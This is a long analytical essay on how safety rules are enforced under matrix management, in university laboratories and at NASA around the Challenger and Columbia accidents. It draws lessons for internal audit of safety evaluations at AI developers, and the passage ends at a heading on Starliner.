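Martin concludes that project managers should not accept functional standards uncritically. In the conclusions he quotes, the review board did not blame the two-boss structure, so the case is weak evidence about matrices. The more useful lesson for an auditor is that a label can put work outside a rule, so nobody has to request an exception. The label "minor update" could have the same effect at an AI developer.

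The product team bears most of the visible burden of obeying the rule, since it would lose three days and perhaps a customer. The safety department would lose almost nothing by insisting. If the team skips the evaluation and criminals misuse the assistant, much of the harm will fall on people outside the company. The project manager therefore has a reason to interpret "substantial" too narrowly. The safety manager would lose little by interpreting it too broadly, even when nobody would learn anything new from another evaluation.

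The engineer also has to think about the next appraisal. Katz and Allen argue that what matters is who the engineer believes controls pay and promotion. Even if both managers agreed on a pay rise, the engineer may conclude that only the safety department has a say if its head announces the rise alone. Martin likewise expects people to be loyal to whoever seems to control their rewards.

He adds that loyalty depends on where people sit. An engineer who sits in the engineering department will feel part of it, he writes, even while spending 80% of the time on a project, and a distance of 200 feet is enough to make a difference. He doesn't name the studies he refers to, so the 200-foot figure deserves some caution. If he is right, a safety engineer who sits with the product team may drift towards the project manager's view even when the safety department writes the engineer's appraisal.

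### What Katz and Allen measured

Katz and Allen tested whether teams with a balance between the two managers perform better. They surveyed more than 2,000 people on 201 research and development teams in two government laboratories, three non-profit organisations and five companies. About half the teams had no matrix. The analysis covered the 104 teams in which at least a quarter of the members formally reported to two managers, though only 66 to 92 of these had complete data for any one question.

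Team members rated the relative influence of their two managers on a scale from 1 (the project manager dominated) to 7 (the functional manager dominated). Katz and Allen averaged the ratings for each team and counted averages from 3.5 to 4.5 as balanced. To measure performance, they asked more senior managers whether each team was doing better or worse than those managers expected, on a five-point scale. On average, four or five managers rated each project, and they largely agreed with each other.

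| Area of influence | Who usually had more of it | Which teams performed best |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the work | The project manager, on more than half the teams | Balanced teams, though the difference was not quite statistically significant |
| Pay and promotion | The functional manager, on almost 80% of teams | Balanced teams; those where the functional manager dominated did worst |
| Assignment of staff to the project | The functional manager, by a smaller margin | No relationship |
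| Influence in the wider organisation | Either manager, in roughly equal numbers; only 13% of teams were balanced | Teams with a dominant project manager; balanced teams did worst |

When Katz and Allen combined the first three areas, the functional manager dominated on about 44% of teams and the project manager on 20%. Only 36% were balanced, which supports Stuckenbruck's impression that an even division of power is unusual in practice. The balanced teams performed significantly better than the rest.

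Typically, the project manager would shape the safety engineer's daily work, while the safety manager would have more say over pay. The Project Management Institute's *Project managers are gaining power within matrix organizations* also describes project managers as having almost no formal authority and less power to reward or punish than functional managers. That should make the safety rule easier to enforce, provided the safety manager hears about the dispute before the launch.

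The result for influence in the wider organisation contradicted Katz and Allen's hypothesis that balance would be best there too. Team members rated the dominant project managers as better connected and better at obtaining resources and settling conflicts with other groups. These abilities could help a team follow a safety rule or avoid it. A well-connected project manager can find the extra computing time to finish an evaluation in five days, but can also persuade an executive that the team doesn't need the evaluation.

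Successful projects might have made their managers influential, instead of the other way round. Katz and Allen therefore looked separately at project managers who had been with their projects for less than two years, who had therefore had little time to build a reputation on them. Teams with a dominant project manager still scored highest, at 3.56, compared with 3.22 where the functional manager dominated and 3.07 where neither did. This makes reverse causation less likely, but executives may have given their strongest managers the most promising projects.

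The larger problem for anyone interested in rules is that Katz and Allen's ratings measured whether a team met senior managers' expectations, not whether it followed rules. A team that skipped a test and shipped on time could have scored well, as long as nothing had gone wrong by the time of the interview. A company could therefore follow their advice and get better-rated projects without knowing whether its teams followed its rules.

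Other research on matrix organisations has a similar focus. *Clarity of manager roles and performance of R&D multidisciplinary projects* (1984) aimed to find out whether defining the two managers' roles better could control the conflict between them, because too much conflict can reduce performance. In *When Two Bosses Are Better Than One*, Levinthal and Workiewicz (2018) note conflicting empirical findings on structures with several bosses. They compared three forms of organisation using an agent-based model, a simulation of many individual decision-makers. They varied how complex the organisation's problems were and how easily those problems could be split into separate parts. Such a simulation can help explain when a second boss improves performance, but it cannot show how often real managers waive a safety test.

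### Role conflict among safety professionals

Role conflict means that people or duties make incompatible demands on someone. Role ambiguity means that the person doesn't know what others expect, how they will judge the work or which demand comes first. The safety engineer has a role conflict if one boss says to run the evaluation and the other says to skip it. If neither has explained what "substantial" means, the engineer's role is also ambiguous. A written definition would reduce the ambiguity, but the two bosses could still disagree about whether to follow it.

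Matrices seem to make roles less clear. McKinsey's *Revisiting the matrix organization* reports a Gallup survey in which US workers in matrices were less sure than other employees of what their employers expected of them, although they reported some benefits for collaboration. The survey covered workers in general, not safety staff in particular.

The closest evidence on safety staff comes from *Organizational Reporting Structure* (Minnick, 2014), which surveyed members of the American Society of Safety Engineers. These workplace safety professionals mainly advise and warn the managers who run operations. Minnick compared those in what she calls centralised structures, who are grouped with other safety staff, with those in decentralised structures, who are grouped mainly with other occupations and support a particular product line.

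The decentralised staff reported more role conflict, averaging 36.92 on a standard questionnaire compared with 34.55 for the centralised staff. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = .004), but it is modest, at less than a third of the standard deviation within either group. Minnick also reports that the decentralised staff had more role ambiguity, but their printed average is lower, at 14.44 compared with 16.81 for the centralised staff. A higher score may have meant a clearer role, though Minnick does not explain the discrepancy.

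Only 442 of the 3,200 members she approached replied, and people frustrated with their bosses may have been more likely to answer. She also compared staff by where their main group sits, not by whether they have one boss or two, since staff in either structure can have a secondary reporting line to the other side. The result suggests that a safety engineer who belongs primarily to a product team will feel more torn than one who belongs primarily to a safety department, even if both have the same two managers.

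Minnick also asked what people would change about their jobs. Of 657 usable answers, 29% concerned management support, 12% authority and 11% reporting structure. One respondent had three bosses. Only one of them wrote the performance rating, and the respondent did not know whether the other two contributed to it. Respondents showed no overwhelming preference for either structure.

Some of the advice that Minnick reviews would put safety staff closer to the people they check. She cites the safety writer Petersen, who recommended in 1975 that safety staff report to a boss who has influence and wants safety, have a channel to top management, and sit under the executive in charge of the company's main activity. At an AI developer, that executive might well be the one responsible for launches. Safety staff would have a powerful ally when the executive cared about an evaluation, but otherwise they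 would have no obvious recourse except the channel to top management.

Minnick writes that no one has tested whether role conflict makes safety professionals less effective, and she calls for studies that compare the safety performance of organisations with different reporting structures. Such studies could still miss uneven enforcement of rules, because a company could have a low overall accident rate while exempting a favoured plant from many of them.

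### Does role conflict lead to uneven enforcement?

There is good evidence that employees with two bosses face conflicting demands. Stuckenbruck lists conflicting guidance among the inherent problems of a matrix, and the survey evidence is consistent with this. It is plausible that employees then follow the boss who controls their pay, but Katz and Allen asked engineers about their managers' influence and did not observe whom the engineers obeyed when the managers disagreed. If employees do follow the stronger boss, the company may enforce its rules unevenly.

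The last step needs a further assumption. If all six project managers press their safety engineers to skip an evaluation, and all six engineers give in, there is plenty of role conflict and the rule has almost no effect, but the company has applied it evenly.

Now suppose one project manager is so powerful that the engineer on that team no longer thinks of the safety department as a boss. That engineer skips evaluations and feels little conflict about it, while the other five argue with their project managers and finish most of their evaluations. Enforcement is very uneven, but the engineer on the team with the worst record would report the least strain, so an audit unit that used a staff survey to look for trouble would go to the wrong teams.

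Uneven enforcement requires the balance of power to differ between teams. Katz and Allen found that it differed widely, but their teams came from ten organisations, so some of the variation must lie between employers. They did notice that the share of people with two bosses varied considerably between projects even within one organisation. Stuckenbruck observes that people vary greatly in how well they work under stress, so even two engineers with equally demanding project managers might give different answers about the same model.

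How companies settle disputes may matter more than how much conflict their staff feel. Minnick draws on work by Hax and Majluf, who describe how the manager of a central department makes the final decision in its disputes. In a company organised by product, middle managers prefer to settle disputes at a lower level because they don't want their unit to look badly run. If six product teams each settle the meaning of "substantial" privately, they could easily arrive at six meanings, and none would have a reason to write theirs down. A head of safety who decided all six cases might be too strict or too lenient, but would know about all of them.

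The management scholars Davis and Lawrence describe several disorders of the matrix that could have the same effect. In Stuckenbruck's summary, "decision strangulation" includes having to clear every issue with functional managers and sending every disagreement up both chains of command. A team with a tight schedule would be tempted to stop asking for clearance. Davis and Lawrence also observed that companies tend to abandon the matrix in an economic downturn, when executives want tighter control. A safety manager might similarly lose authority over launches if a competitor released a better model, particularly for the product that mattered most to revenue. Davis and Lawrence were describing how organisations fail in general, so applying their findings to safety rules is a guess.

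Staffing can also make enforcement uneven, even if everyone follows the rules. Katz and Allen describe project managers competing for the best specialists, while functional managers try to move weaker performers onto project budgets. If the flagship product gets the strongest evaluators and a small product gets the weakest, both teams may complete the required evaluation, but the flagship would face the stricter test, and only its evaluation would be likely to find a subtle danger. An auditor who checked only whether each evaluation took place would miss the difference.

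### How a second boss can protect a rule

There is a good argument that a rule is harder to override when the engineer who enforces it has two bosses. An engineer whose only boss is the product manager has to enforce the rule against the person who sets the launch date, assigns the work and writes the engineer's appraisal. If the engineer also answers to a safety manager, the product manager can no longer settle the question alone. The engineer can say that the safety department requires an evaluation, which is easier than defending it as a personal opinion, and the two managers can discuss any disagreement between themselves.

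On this view, role conflict is partly a sign that the matrix is working. Stuckenbruck wrote in 1979 that there was no evidence that multiple authority and role conflict made organisations ineffective. This offers limited reassurance, because Katz and Allen reported two years later that almost nobody had systematically studied how effective matrices were. But their own finding that teams did best when both managers influenced internal matters gives this view some support.

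A safety manager can also compare teams, which an engineer on one team cannot do. If three engineers ask in the same month whether retraining counts as a substantial change, the safety manager can give them all the same answer and notice that the flagship team never asked. Comparing teams is probably the best protection a matrix offers against rules being applied unevenly, because it does not depend on any engineer being brave.

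The protection works only if the safety manager has some power of their own. According to PMI, project managers get some of their power from the budget, because functional managers depend on projects for funds. If product teams pay for the evaluators they borrow, a safety manager who annoys the largest team may have to let people go. NASA had this problem, because its safety staff depended on money from the programmes they checked. The safety manager also needs enough standing to be heard. University safety officers often struggle to be heard when they inspect a senior scientist's laboratory.

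Stuckenbruck warns that staff may play one boss against the other, and an engineer can do this to avoid the rule. An engineer who wants to leave on time can ask the project manager whether the change is substantial, accept a convenient "no" and never tell the safety department. A company can make this harder by requiring the safety manager to confirm every decision that an evaluation is unnecessary. That would add some delay, but far less than sending all decisions up both chains of command.

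Appraisals are harder to arrange, because what helps a project may weaken a safety rule. Martin wants everyone who uses an employee's services to help evaluate the work, and Katz and Allen found better performance where both managers influenced pay. But a project manager with an equal say over the safety engineer's pay could punish the engineer for delaying a launch. Government projects in Katz and Allen's study did best when the project manager controlled pay and promotion, but that arrangement would make the engineer even less independent.

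A reasonable compromise would be for the project manager to comment on whether the engineer's work was accurate, prompt and clearly explained, and for the safety manager to decide the rating. The safety manager should disregard complaints that the evaluation delayed the project. The engineer should know about this arrangement in advance, because otherwise it will not affect what happens on launch day.

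### Measuring enforcement directly

Neither Katz and Allen nor Minnick compared how different teams handled the same rule. A study of enforcement would need the same records of exceptions, refusals and risk that an auditor uses to compare teams, and a measure of which manager had more influence. Researchers could then check whether teams with dominant project managers obtained more exceptions than other teams whose models posed the same risk.

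An audit unit is better placed to do this than an outside academic, since it may already have access to the approval records. It could borrow Katz and Allen's seven-point scale and ask safety engineers which manager has more say over their work, their pay and their assignment to the team. Engineers should answer anonymously where possible, but with only one safety engineer on each team, project managers could easily guess who said what. The unit might have to publish only the overall pattern across teams.

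The unit would also have to look at decisions that never led to a request. For every model change that a team classed as minor, it could ask who chose the label, whether the safety manager knew, and whether another team had run a full evaluation after a similar change. Six product teams are too few to compare kinds of boss statistically with any reliability, but an auditor could still compare two similar changes and ask the managers why only one of them led to an evaluation.

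## University laboratories: safety staff inspecting senior scientists

A safety officer who inspects a university laboratory can report an overfull waste container to the professor in charge, but usually has no authority to make the professor empty it. The professor has more prestige than the officer, brings in research money the university needs, and may know more about the experiment that produced the waste. The sociologist Susan Silbey and several colleagues have spent years studying such inspections. Their work includes a count of who broke the rules, which the research on matrix organisations lacks.

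### Owners, inspectors and consequences

The principal investigator, the scientist who raises the money and runs the laboratory, is responsible for its hazards. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) describes how one large, unnamed research university in the eastern United States inspects its laboratories. A member of each laboratory, usually a student or the laboratory manager, checks it every week, and inspectors visit twice a year. Each department has a coordinator who oversees compliance, with help from central specialists in hazards such as radiation and chemical waste. After an inspection, the principal investigator receives the findings and instructions to fix the problems.

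If the violation isn't corrected, the coordinator can send reminders, explain the rule again or go to the department's safety committee. After repeated failures, a third letter threatens to close the laboratory and notify the federal agencies that fund it. That letter always worked, but Basbug and colleagues searched the university's records and found that the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations, only for financial misconduct or scientific fraud. A professor who knew this could reasonably have treated the first two letters as optional.

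Inspectors can find a hazard without getting it fixed. In December 2008 a chemical spilled from a syringe and ignited the sweater of Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. Basbug and colleagues recount that inspectors had told the professor two months earlier that people in the laboratory were not wearing lab coats. Nobody fixed the problem, and the safety staff did not follow up.

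### Rank and recorded violations

Basbug and colleagues analysed inspection records from 236 laboratories in nine departments between 2006 and 2010. Tenured professors ran 182 of the laboratories, and untenured scientists ran the other 54. Inspectors recorded 5,057 violations, about 6.6 per laboratory per year. These ranged from untidiness to faulty fume hoods and mishandled chemical waste, and each counted as one violation.

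The researchers measured status by tenure and power by research funding. They expected both to be associated with more violations, because experiments suggest that powerful people focus on their own goals and pay less attention to others' advice. Most of their comparisons adjust for the laboratory's size, department and publications, and for the professor's background and years at the university.

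| Comparison | Difference in violations per year | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured and untenured, no adjustments | 2.3 more for tenured | Below 1% |
| Tenured and untenured, adjusted | 2.9 more for tenured | Below 5% |
| Tenured and untenured, also adjusted for funding | 0.8 fewer for tenured | Not significant |
| Ten times the funding, adjusted | 1.5 more | Below 5% |
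| Ten times the funding, same laboratory over time | 1.8 more | Below 10% |
| Same laboratory when its funding is in the top 5%, compared with below the median | 5.6 more | Below 1% |

The figures for ten times the funding are conversions, because the published coefficients are for the logarithm of funding.

The gap in violations between tenured and untenured scientists disappears once the analysis accounts for funding. Missing data may explain part of this change, since the number of laboratories falls from 170 to 153. But tenured professors also tended to have more funding, and funding seems to explain the violations better than tenure does. Basbug and colleagues still list tenure among their main findings, although only their simpler comparisons support it.

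The funding result is more reliable, but a laboratory with more money may own more chemicals and equipment, and so have more opportunities to break a rule. Adjusting for staff and publications only partly corrects for this, because two laboratories with 18 people each can hold very different amounts of solvent. An auditor at an AI developer would face the same problem when comparing a team that runs 400 experiments a month with one that runs 40. Violations per experiment would be a fairer measure than total violations.

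The records give better evidence about how scientists follow rules than about how inspectors enforce them. The same team inspected each laboratory throughout, and everyone used the same form, so changes of inspector cannot explain the pattern. But the data include only the violations that inspectors wrote down. The true gap is larger than the recorded one if inspectors overlooked problems in powerful professors' laboratories, and smaller if they searched those laboratories more thoroughly. To show that enforcement was uneven, researchers would also need to know whether an untenured scientist with the same violations received the threatening letter sooner.

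The researchers also conducted 105 interviews with coordinators and other safety staff, who described three ways professors avoided dealing with findings. Some professors denied that the rules were relevant to them, some disputed that a particular problem was a real hazard, and some delegated the repair to a student or employee and took no further interest. One professor whose laboratory had the same violations for several years told the safety committee that he had kept getting the findings but "didn't think they were important". He improved after the committee intervened, though the coordinator still had to prod his laboratory.

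These accounts come from the inspectors, and a professor might describe the same events as a dispute with someone who did not understand the science. The accounts also concern a small minority of the faculty. Still, they help explain why sending better reports might not be enough.

### How coordinators gained influence

In 1999 inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency recorded more than 3,000 violations in five days at a research university. All but one were minor, but the inspectors could not work out who was responsible for what. The university agreed to build a new safety management system. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) reports a six-year study of that system and calls the university Eastern University. It may well be the university that Basbug and colleagues studied, so the two studies should not count as evidence from separate institutions.

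Eastern's departments hired coordinators to inspect laboratories and persuade scientists to correct problems. The coordinators had some laboratory experience but little specialist training, and the university's existing specialists ignored them as much as possible. The official guidance was not much help either. Coordinators were supposed to check whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", but the guidance did not define "appropriately" or "not in use".

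The coordinators began meeting weekly to compare problems. One problem was what scientists could pour down the sink. The university's specialists had given conflicting advice about this, and the coordinators asked scientists, maintenance staff, contacts at other universities and one coordinator's spouse. Some scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified whatever they poured away. According to Huising and Silbey, this had once been true in one building, and several buildings from the 1960s had tanks that neutralised acids. But later renovations had removed or disconnected some of the tanks, and scientists who moved between buildings had kept their old habits.

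The specialists had tailored their advice to each building but had not explained why the advice differed. Exceptions at an AI developer could spread in the same way. Suppose a security specialist lets one team turn off a monitoring tool because the team's test machines have no internet connection. If the approval omits the reason, an engineer who later moves to another team may turn the tool off there too, believing that the company allows it.

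The coordinators eventually had stickers placed above laboratory sinks across the university, listing 11 categories of substances that could go down the drain. Everything else had to go to a waste contractor. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators conceded that the list was imperfect but preferred a rule that people could remember and follow. A common rule also makes it easier to spot when the rule is applied unevenly, because an auditor can compare two laboratories without first finding out what private advice each received.

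Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. The coordinators used their relationships and local knowledge to keep practice close to the rules, while accepting that it would never match them exactly. The approach depended on outside inspectors coming back, on the coordinators having enough free time to investigate, and on their superiors leaving them to do the work.

The coordinators could not close a building, but they could help scientists satisfy the outside inspectors who could. A city inspector had recently emptied a building until its corridors were clear enough, and scientists begged the coordinators to help them avoid another interruption. The Environmental Protection Agency also returned, and in the seventh year it declared the university compliant, although it acknowledged that some rules were not followed perfectly all the time.

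Persistence helped with individuals too. Basbug and colleagues describe a department head who repeatedly failed to take his annual online safety training. The coordinator made an appointment and sat with him for two hours, guiding him through it. The professor learned something about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. No coordinator could do this for every scientist, but it is feasible for the few who refuse. The case also shows how awkward the reporting lines can be, since Eastern's coordinators reported to their department heads.

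Huising and Silbey chose Eastern partly because its leaders were strongly committed to environmental safety, so it is a favourable case. Even there, a few coordinators never joined the group, and some of those soon left. Senior managers attributed the successful coordinators' results to individual talent and did not notice how much these coordinators relied on each other. A company that copied the job description without leaving time for this collaboration might get much less from the role.

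### Why routine chores gave inspectors authority

Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, compared two groups of specialists who oversaw the same 71 laboratories at Eastern. Health physicists were responsible for radioactive materials and biosafety officers for biological ones. The groups had similar expertise and legal duties. Scientists needed an internal licence to work with either kind of material, so both groups had some formal authority, but they still had to persuade people every day to follow the rules.

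The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They reviewed research plans, trained staff and inspected each laboratory once a year, and left the chores of waste collection and equipment checks to others. The health physicists did expert work too, but they also collected waste, delivered supplies and tested floors and sinks for contamination, which took them into each laboratory two or three times a month.

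Scientists complained about both groups during Huising's fieldwork. There were seven complaints about the health physicists, who resolved them all within the laboratories. There were 13 about the biosafety officers, who resolved only two, and the other 11 reached managers. The managers made the officers write down their procedures, then transferred some of their responsibilities to the departments. They also moved the disposal of contaminated needles and glass to the health physicists, who were given more staff and money.

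The same rule could have very different results depending on who enforced it. Health physicists and biosafety officers both required scientists to keep laboratory doors closed, which was a nuisance for people carrying equipment. When a health physicist found a door open, he listened to the complaints, sympathised, insisted on the rule and came back to check over the next two days. The sympathy was credible because health physicists had to get their own carts through the same doors. The biosafety officers mentioned open doors at annual inspections and did not realise how much scientists resented the rule. When the department coordinators asked which regulation required it, the officers admitted that none did, and the university changed the policy.

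Huising makes a good case that regular, useful contact can give staff authority that expertise alone does not. But she compared only two groups at one university, and she measured whether complaints reached managers, not whether people had accidents. The health physicists kept control of their work and appear to have corrected many mistakes, but this does not show that their rules made the laboratories safer.

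### When cooperation becomes leniency

The methods safety staff used to win researchers' cooperation also kept problems out of the records. One health physicist found a contaminated needle in a bin without a protective container. He told the researchers to move the needles to the right container, left them supplies and arranged for the laboratory's staff to be retrained within a week, but managers never heard about it. Another health physicist said the advantage of fixing things on the spot is that nobody complains and "there is no record".

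This was probably better for that laboratory than a formal reprimand months later, but the university as a whole lost information. If 20 laboratories made the same mistake, each quiet correction would look like a minor local matter, and nobody would discover that the training was confusing. Quiet corrections could also hide uneven enforcement. An inspector who corrected friendly laboratories informally and reported hostile ones would make the hostile ones look more dangerous in the records. None of these studies measured whether inspectors did this.

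Favours create a similar risk. The health physicists once lent their own laboratory space to a demanding professor, who felt indebted to them and later gave one of them valuable information about his department and others. An inspector who relies on a professor for such information has something to lose by reporting him.

The change to the door policy is more ambiguous. The coordinators worked closely with scientists and took up their complaint, which led to a weaker rule. The coordinators may have been lenient, or they may have shown good judgement, since scientists argued that opening doors while carrying chemicals made spills more likely. Someone with no stake in the relationship would have been better placed to decide which.

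Distance from the researchers does not guarantee good judgement either. A biosafety officer who found a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge during the holidays treated it as serious and went straight to the professor. Huising notes that forbidden food and drink are common in laboratories, and health physicists dealt with them by talking to the researchers. If inspectors react strongly to minor infringements, people may become better at hiding serious ones.

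An AI developer could divide these roles. Safety specialists in the second line could work closely with product teams to fix small problems, while the audit unit checked a sample of their work. The specialists would need to keep a short log of informal corrections, recording the date, team, rule and fix. The developer should not penalise minor mistakes recorded in the log, or people would stop admitting to them. The auditors could then see whether one team received 30 informal corrections for something that earned another team a formal finding.

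Auditors can borrow some of the health physicists' habits without repairing the controls they audit. They can sit in on an evaluation and explain a finding in person before it goes to management. If one auditor gets to know a team well, a colleague who doesn't work with that team could decide how serious the auditor's findings are.

### How far an AI developer resembles a university

Like well-funded professors, leading AI researchers are scarce, their employers depend on them, and they usually understand their work better than the person checking it. Their methods may also change faster than the rules. A researcher could easily dispute a finding on technical grounds that the auditor cannot assess, or leave a junior engineer to answer it. The nearest equivalent to a large research grant would be a large share of the company's computing power, so an audit unit could check whether the teams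 with the most computing power also have the most unresolved findings.

The comparison with AI companies is weaker in other respects. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) lists the influence of academic hierarchy among the features that make university laboratories unique, and Basbug and colleagues caution that private research firms may differ. A tenured professor with outside funding is hard to overrule, but an AI company owns the computers its researchers use and can reassign staff or stop a project the same day. Its executives therefore have less excuse for leaving a finding unresolved, though they may hesitate to act against a star researcher who could leave for a competitor.

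AI work also leaves more digital records than laboratory work, so an auditor depends less on visits than the health physicists did. But logs may not show everything a visitor would notice. One experienced health physicist paid extra attention to laboratories that seemed tense, because people close to publishing a result made more mistakes. An auditor might notice similar tension by spending time with a team in the week before a launch.

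A careless chemist may be the first person to get hurt, so people in the laboratory have a personal reason to listen to the inspector, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on strangers. The precautions for radioactive materials used in research have also been well established since the Second World War, while AI developers are still working out which tests and safeguards are effective. A researcher who disputes an AI safety rule is therefore more likely to have a valid objection than one who disputes a radiation rule.

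Eastern's coordinators could also rely on scientists' fear of outside inspectors, some of whom could order everyone out of a building. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish criticism, within limits, but they cannot halt a training run. An internal audit unit would need similar backing from its board, and teams would probably take its findings more seriously if the board had stopped a project at least once.

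## NASA: safety staff paid by the programmes they checked

NASA, the US space agency, lost the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and the Columbia in February 2003. Each accident killed all seven astronauts on board. NASA had safety specialists throughout this period, but many relied on the programmes they checked for funding. Investigators of both accidents concluded that the specialists lacked independence, and the Columbia investigators also recommended taking some decisions away from the Shuttle's managers.

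Three NASA centres shared most of the work on the Shuttle. The Johnson Space Center managed the programme, the Marshall Space Flight Center was responsible for the booster rockets and the fuel tank, and the Kennedy Space Center prepared each Shuttle for launch.

### Why safety staff were absent in 1986

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch because hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before, managers at Marshall had discussed the launch by teleconference with Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found that nobody had thought to invite anyone responsible for safety, reliability or quality. Those staff also had no representative on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. After many hours of testimony,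 the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality assurance answered to the director who oversaw development of the Shuttle's hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices answered to the supervisors who prepared the Shuttle for flight. NASA's Chief Engineer, at headquarters, had overall responsibility for safety, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth. Several safety offices shrank after NASA declared the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, although more flights meant more problems to track.

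The safety staff had missed the problem too. The O-rings in this type of joint were damaged or leaked gas on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to Challenger's last, the 25th. Nobody analysed the trend, although finding it required only time to count the incidents and no authority over engineers. Marshall's head of quality later told the Rogers Commission that his staff had the data and that it "just jumps off the page" when properly assembled.

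Safety staff were partly responsible for some information no longer being passed on. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring centres such as Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends to the programme's managers at Johnson. Johnson's head of safety had submitted the change because he thought the old requirements were unproductive now that the Shuttle was operational. In 1984 and 1985, neither the programme manager's office nor Johnson's safety department was on the distribution list for Marshall's monthly problem reports.

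Marshall had a formal means of stopping a launch. After severe O-ring erosion on a flight in April 1985, it placed a "launch constraint" on the next six flights, which is NASA's term for a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. The rules required Marshall to tell the programme's managers at Johnson, but it did not. The flights went ahead, and nobody outside Marshall could ask why because they did not know about the constraint.

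The commission recommended a new safety office at headquarters. Its head would report directly to the NASA administrator, have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency and be independent of NASA's programmes.

### How programmes bought safety

NASA created the office in July 1986, but without the powers the commission intended. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head of the new office set policy and gave advice, while programme managers organised safety work as they saw fit. The managers bought this work from the safety departments at NASA's centres, and their budgets limited how much they could buy.

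Because each programme paid for its own safety staff, two equally dangerous programmes could get different amounts of checking if one had more money. A programme that was short of money might also buy less safety work just when it was cutting spending on everything else. The arrangement probably made coverage uneven, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not demonstrate this, because it did not measure how much coverage varied. Its main objection was that the safety specialists depended for their livelihoods on the programmes they oversaw.

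The chief of the Space Shuttle safety division at Johnson represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters at important points in the safety process. He also ran the review used to inform headquarters of safety concerns before a launch, so he was assessing his own work. NASA's inspector general had criticised this overlap in 2001. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate that a Shuttle was ready to fly and could refuse to sign, but it relied on one of the programme's own advisers to learn when it should refuse.

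In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. It called for central funding, which NASA did not introduce. In 1999 a team appointed by NASA found that the safety organisation was still not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body one "key" each to a launch, so that any of them could stop it.

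These reviewers could only make recommendations. The finding about funding remained unresolved for 13 years, through several changes of leadership, which is strong evidence that an organisation can receive accurate reports and still not change.

### The silence during Columbia's last flight

During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the wing. The damage let in hot gas when the Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later. Foam had struck Shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

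Engineers assessing the debris strike wanted images of the wing in orbit. The programme's managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was in danger without the images that might have shown it. They relied on a computer model for debris about 400 times smaller than the piece that had hit the wing. They briefed colleagues for 40 minutes, but the managers running the mission received a three-minute version.

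This time safety staff were present among the engineers assessing the debris, in the room where staff evaluated problems, and on the team managing the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were largely silent in all three. It attributed this to their lack of capability and resources independent of the programme. They could either endorse the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information and more analysts.

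The investigators did not identify anyone who had kept quiet to protect a budget. Financial dependence may still have mattered, because a programme that decides how much safety work to fund may never fund the analysis needed to contradict it. Some safety staff may also have believed that foam was harmless, as most managers did.

NASA had granted so many waivers for dangerous Shuttle parts that its records of them were almost useless as a warning. The Shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace the part. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

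NASA's problem database included a foam strike only if someone had classed it as an "in-flight anomaly", and different offices made that decision at different times. An auditor who relied on the database would have undercounted the strikes. An AI developer's records would have the same gap if they included only the events that product teams had chosen to call incidents.

### What the Columbia investigators recommended

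The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organisations that had good safety records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, managers could not change a requirement without approval from both the body responsible for it and the body that verified compliance. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, independently checked Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

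The comparison is suggestive, but all three organisations were successes, and the investigators did not look for one that had an independent authority and failed anyway. The Air Force and commercial figures may also reflect differences in rockets and budgets.

They drew two main recommendations from it. The first was for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for the Shuttle's technical requirements and for every waiver to them. At a minimum, it would:

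- develop and maintain technical standards for the whole Shuttle programme
- be the only body that could grant waivers to those standards
- analyse trends and risks, from individual subsystems up to the whole enterprise
- own the systems for analysing possible failures and reporting hazards
- analyse how hazards in different parts of the Shuttle could combine
- decide what counted as an anomaly
- independently verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch
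- approve the terms on which NASA would recertify the ageing Shuttles

Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The second recommendation was that the headquarters safety office should "have direct line authority over the entire Space Shuttle Program safety organization" and have its own resources. This would have protected the safety staff's ability to report by giving them a boss and a budget outside the programme. They still could not have given orders to the Shuttle's engineers, and the power to refuse would have belonged to the technical authority.

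At an AI developer, the equivalent of the technical authority would be a group of engineers who work outside the product teams, control the release gate and grant all exceptions. The developer would still need an audit unit to check the group's decisions.

Of the eight powers, the most useful may have been deciding what counts as an anomaly. An engineer outside the programme could have classed every foam strike as an anomaly, and the programme would then have had to explain each one before flying again. This check comes much earlier than a refusal to sign a launch certificate, which happens when the crew is nearly ready and refusing is most disruptive.

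According to Warwick, the investigators had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years.

### Technical authority and Starliner

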